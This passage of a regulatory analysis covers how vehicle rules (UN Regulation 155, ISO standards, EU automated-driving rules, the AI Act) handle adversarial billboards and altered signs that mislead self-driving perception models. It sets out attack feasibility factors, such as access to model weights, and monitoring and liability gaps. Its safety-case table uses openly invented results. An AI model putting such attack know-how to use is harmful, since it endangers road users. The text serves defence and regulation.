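In the EU and many other countries, an authority has to approve a new type of car before the maker can sell it. In the United States, makers certify their own cars, and the road-safety agency, NHTSA, can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. Two binding texts matter most for roadside attacks. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum for international vehicle rules, covers vehicle cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles. The table compares them with the main standards, guidance and AI law.

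| Text | Status | How it covers manipulated surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in countries that apply it | By implication, as "any other relevant risk" |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), cybersecurity engineering | Voluntary; widely used to meet Regulation 155 | By implication; it gives a method for finding threats |
| ISO 21448 (2022), hazards from the limits of a function working as designed | Voluntary | Covers misread surroundings but excludes cybersecurity threats |
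| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), AI in road vehicles | Voluntary | By implication, as a wrong output from an AI component |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding in the EU | By implication, as a false or missed detection |
| EU AI Act (2024), Article 15 | Affects cars only through later vehicle rules | Names inputs designed to make a model err |
| NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) | Voluntary | Names altered road signs and triggering false detections |

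The NHTSA guidance is the most explicit about altered signs, but it is voluntary. Under the binding texts, much depends on whether the maker, or the authority checking its work, decides that a misleading billboard is a relevant risk.

### What Regulation 155 requires

According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from a security company, Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. For each vehicle type, it must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test the protection. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures, focusing on the highest risks.

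An annex lists threats that every maker has to consider, but it doesn't mention billboards, altered signs or false road markings. The closest entry to a billboard attack is manipulating the information that a sensor collects, such as by using a magnet on a gearbox sensor. A billboard also changes what a sensor collects, but that entry concerns physical manipulation of the car's own systems, and a billboard attack doesn't involve touching the car.

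The list is a minimum, since the maker must also consider any other relevant risk. UNECE defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. After the published tests on commercial cars, a maker could hardly argue that altered signs are irrelevant to a car that reads them. A UN workshop reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) also concluded that the annex should not become a checklist.

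In practice, a maker could still leave billboards out of its risk assessment. It has to protect the vehicle against the risks in that assessment, so an omission has consequences only if the authority notices it. The listed countermeasures also fit billboards poorly. One is to verify that messages are authentic, which is impossible for a picture beside the road. Comparing data from different sources, which the annex suggests against falsified driving data, is more useful. If no listed measure is sufficient, the maker has to find another.

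ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to do the assessment. The maker identifies what needs protection, works out how someone could attack it, and rates the attack's harm and feasibility. One rating method considers the time and expertise needed, knowledge of the target, the window of opportunity and the equipment. For DeepBillboard, the window of opportunity is easy to get because anyone can rent a billboard for weeks, and the equipment is a computer and a large printer. The main obstacle is knowledge, since the attacker needs the model's weights. If someone extracted them from a car, the attack would become more feasible, and the maker would have to update its assessment.

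A simpler method in the same standard rates the feasibility of an attack by the access it requires. Network attacks rate highest, and attacks that need physical access rate lowest. A billboard attack needs neither network nor physical access to the car. A team that classed it as a physical attack would give it the lowest feasibility rating, although one billboard can affect every car that passes.

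### How a billboard can fall between two teams

Security analysis covers what someone who wants to cause harm could do, while safety analysis covers what could go wrong without any such intent. A misleading billboard belongs in both, because an attacker's pattern or an ordinary advertisement might trigger the same weakness in a network.

The safety and security teams can each have a good reason to give a network's weakness to adversarial patterns a low priority. The safety team, following ISO 21448, looks for conditions in the surroundings that trigger a hazard, and may find that a pattern optimised against this network would almost never occur by chance. The security team may decide that few attackers could get the network's weights. Neither team then fixes the network, even if the safety team's tests show that a small steering error takes the car out of its lane and the security team knows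 that a supplier has lost a copy of the software.

The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles split the work between two analyses. The maker's safety analysis must cover the car misunderstanding its surroundings and intentional tampering with the driving system, while the analysis under Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity threats. A billboard can mislead the car without anyone tampering with the driving system, so either team could assume that the other is responsible. The rules do require the departments to communicate effectively. ISO/TS 5083, listed in BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025), also combines guidance on the safety of automated driving with some on cybersecurity.

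The safety and security teams can share one record for each surface. The control boards described earlier help sort the results. If a plain dark board makes the car swerve, the safety team has an ordinary fault to fix. If only the optimised board does, the security team has to work out who could make one. Both teams use the same measurement of how far the car moved.

### Rules for automated driving

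The EU rules compare a fully automated vehicle's risk with that of a manually driven one, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. For adversarial objects, the scenario comparison is much stricter. For example, an automated car might have 20% fewer crashes than human drivers overall but leave its lane in 1% of passes by an adversarial billboard. It could easily pass the overall comparison because such billboards are rare, but it would probably fail in the billboard scenario because the pattern has no comparable effect on people. The result therefore depends on whether the authority accepts the billboard as a safety-relevant scenario. The rules cover "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios, and researchers have been publishing such attacks since 2017.

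These rules apply to only a few uses, such as shuttles in a predefined area, and originally limited makers to 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves. Such a car may rely on markers in the car park to find its position, and its maker must secure any outside information the car uses. This requirement arguably covers tampering with a marker, which makes it one of the closest provisions to a rule on manipulated surroundings.

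A broader UN regulation is pending. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. They include a draft regulation, number 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, those countries have six months to object, so the regulation can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

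Regulation 185 relies more on the maker's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This suits adversarial patterns in one respect, because a fixed test with a published pattern would soon be out of date. But the maker also chooses its own tests, so the authority needs enough expertise to notice a missing one. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a similar approach to AI in vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs summarises it as regulating the maker's processes without AI tests for each product.

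The United States doesn't have to adopt the parallel global rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of them, and can give notice if it is unable to do so. China told the UN working group that it was preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark, which raises the same question about billboards as the EU comparison.

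Most cars on sale only assist the driver. Under the UN rules for such systems, the driver remains responsible and has to monitor the road at all times. However, the lane-centring experiments showed that the driver may not react in time.

The EU AI Act addresses adversarial patterns most directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. But the Act exempts AI in vehicles under EU type-approval law from most of its duties, including this one. The Commission must instead take those duties into account when it writes vehicle rules for AI safety components. The recitals of the Commission's March 2026 amendment don't mention the Act, so a maker can't yet cite them for a specific robustness test.

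### A safety argument for the billboard

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a safety case as a set of claims, the arguments for them and the evidence. The example below is for an imaginary car, and all the results are invented. The car steers with an end-to-end driving model, and a separate check compares the planned path with a stored map and slows the car if they disagree.

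| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On straight roads, at up to 20 mph, by day and at dusk, a printed billboard at a normal advertising site won't make the car leave its lane |
| Argument | The map check catches a wrong path before the car has moved 0.285 m sideways, enough to leave a narrow local lane |
| Simulation | 3,000 closed-loop approaches, with new patterns optimised against both the model and the map check; no lane departures |
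| Track test | 60 runs with each of two printed patterns, one made with the model's weights and one without; no lane departures and a largest deviation of 0.14 m |
| Ordinary driving | On 10,000 km of road, including roadworks, the check wrongly slowed the car five times, never sharply |
| Remaining doubt | A better optimisation method; heavy rain; digital billboards; an outdated map |
| Monitoring | The car logs each disagreement between the model and the map, with its position and software version |

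If the runs are independent, the simulation shows with 95% confidence that the car would leave its lane in fewer than about 0.1% of similar approaches. The track test shows only that the rate for each printed pattern is below about 5%, but it uses the real camera, print and steering. A better pattern could still make the car leave its lane more often than either result indicates. The maker would have to test separately whether one object can mislead both the model and the map check.

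The claim is limited to what the evidence covers, so a maker that wants to sell the car for use at 40 mph needs evidence at that speed.

A low average steering error per frame on one public model would be almost no evidence that a car on sale resists these attacks. The car uses a different network, even a small error can take it out of its lane if it lasts, and the attack tested may just have been weak. Tests on the actual car are stronger evidence, especially if outside testers have access to the network's weights, design their patterns to beat the car's defences, and report every run.

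Millions of miles without an incident are weak evidence that cars can resist these attacks, because the cars may never have passed an adversarial billboard. A Regulation 155 certificate shows that the maker has a process for managing risks, but it doesn't show that anyone tested the car against adversarial billboards. After a software update, the maker needs to repeat the billboard tests with patterns made for the new weights.

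### Detecting an attack after sale

Regulation 155 requires vehicle makers to keep monitoring their vehicles on the road for attacks and to report to the authority at least once a year. The report must cover new attacks and confirm that the protections still work. If a maker's reporting or response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the maker's cybersecurity certificate.

A maker can report a billboard attack only if the car records useful data about it. Fully automated vehicles in the EU have to log events such as emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and intentional lane crossings, with the time, position and software version. The list of required events has no separate entry for an unintended drift out of the lane or a mismatch between the camera and another check. To find misleading billboards, a maker therefore needs its own log, preferably with a few seconds of video. Regulation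 155 requires the maker to respect drivers' privacy, particularly their right to consent.

Whether a carmaker has to report a billboard attack can depend on how the reporting rules are worded. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal for the new UN rules that would replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with any identified cybersecurity threat to such an electronic control unit (ECU). A billboard doesn't compromise a control unit in the usual sense, so a maker could more easily leave it out under the old wording. In the United States, NHTSA's 2021 standing order required reports of certain crashes involving automated driving, but it would not cover a swerve without a crash.

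Combined reports from many cars can reveal a site that repeatedly causes errors, which may not be apparent from a single car's log. Suppose 500 connected cars pass a site each day, and the camera and map disagree in one pass in 10,000 for ordinary reasons. That would average 0.05 disagreements a day, with about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more on the same day. If a maker monitored 100,000 such sites and flagged any with three or more disagreements in a day, it would get about two false alarms a day, few enough for a person to check the video. If a billboard caused a disagreement in 10% of passes, the third would come after about 30 cars, or less than an hour and a half if traffic is steady.

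This calculation assumes that ordinary disagreements are independent, which they wouldn't be at new roadworks. The method would also miss an image shown to one car for half a second, because a single event doesn't form a cluster.

### Updating the cars and removing the object

When a carmaker finds a misleading object, it can first send cars a map warning to slow down or ask the driver to take over at that location. This is much faster than retraining a network, but it protects cars only at known sites. Regulation 155 requires the maker to deal with serious vulnerabilities within a "reasonable timeframe" but doesn't specify a number of days. If the correction affects the car's cybersecurity performance, the maker must notify the authority, which can require more tests.

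The carmaker usually has no right to remove the object, so it has to ask the road authority or the billboard's owner. Before asking, it should photograph the object and keep the car's recording so that it can reproduce the error.

The law on removal and punishment is clearest for traffic signs. California's Vehicle Code forbids attaching anything to an official sign without authority, which covers adversarial stickers. It also forbids displaying an unofficial sign in view of a highway if the sign resembles an official one or attempts to direct traffic, and lets the authorities remove it without notice. This second ban would cover a false stop sign and probably a board with an instruction for cars to proceed. It would not cover a billboard with a meaningless pattern, because the pattern neither resembles an official sign nor attempts to direct traffic.

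In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 allows up to seven years in prison for intentionally interfering with a traffic sign, or placing something on or over a road, where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. An adversarial sticker may look harmless to a passer-by, but the court can take into account what the accused knew, including that the sticker was designed to mislead cars. A rented billboard beside the road is harder to prosecute because the attacker hasn't altered a sign or necessarily put anything on or over the road. Hacking laws may not apply either, since the attacker never gains access to the car's computer. A prosecutor might have to rely on general offences against endangering or injuring people, and would need evidence that the pattern was deliberate, such as the optimisation files.
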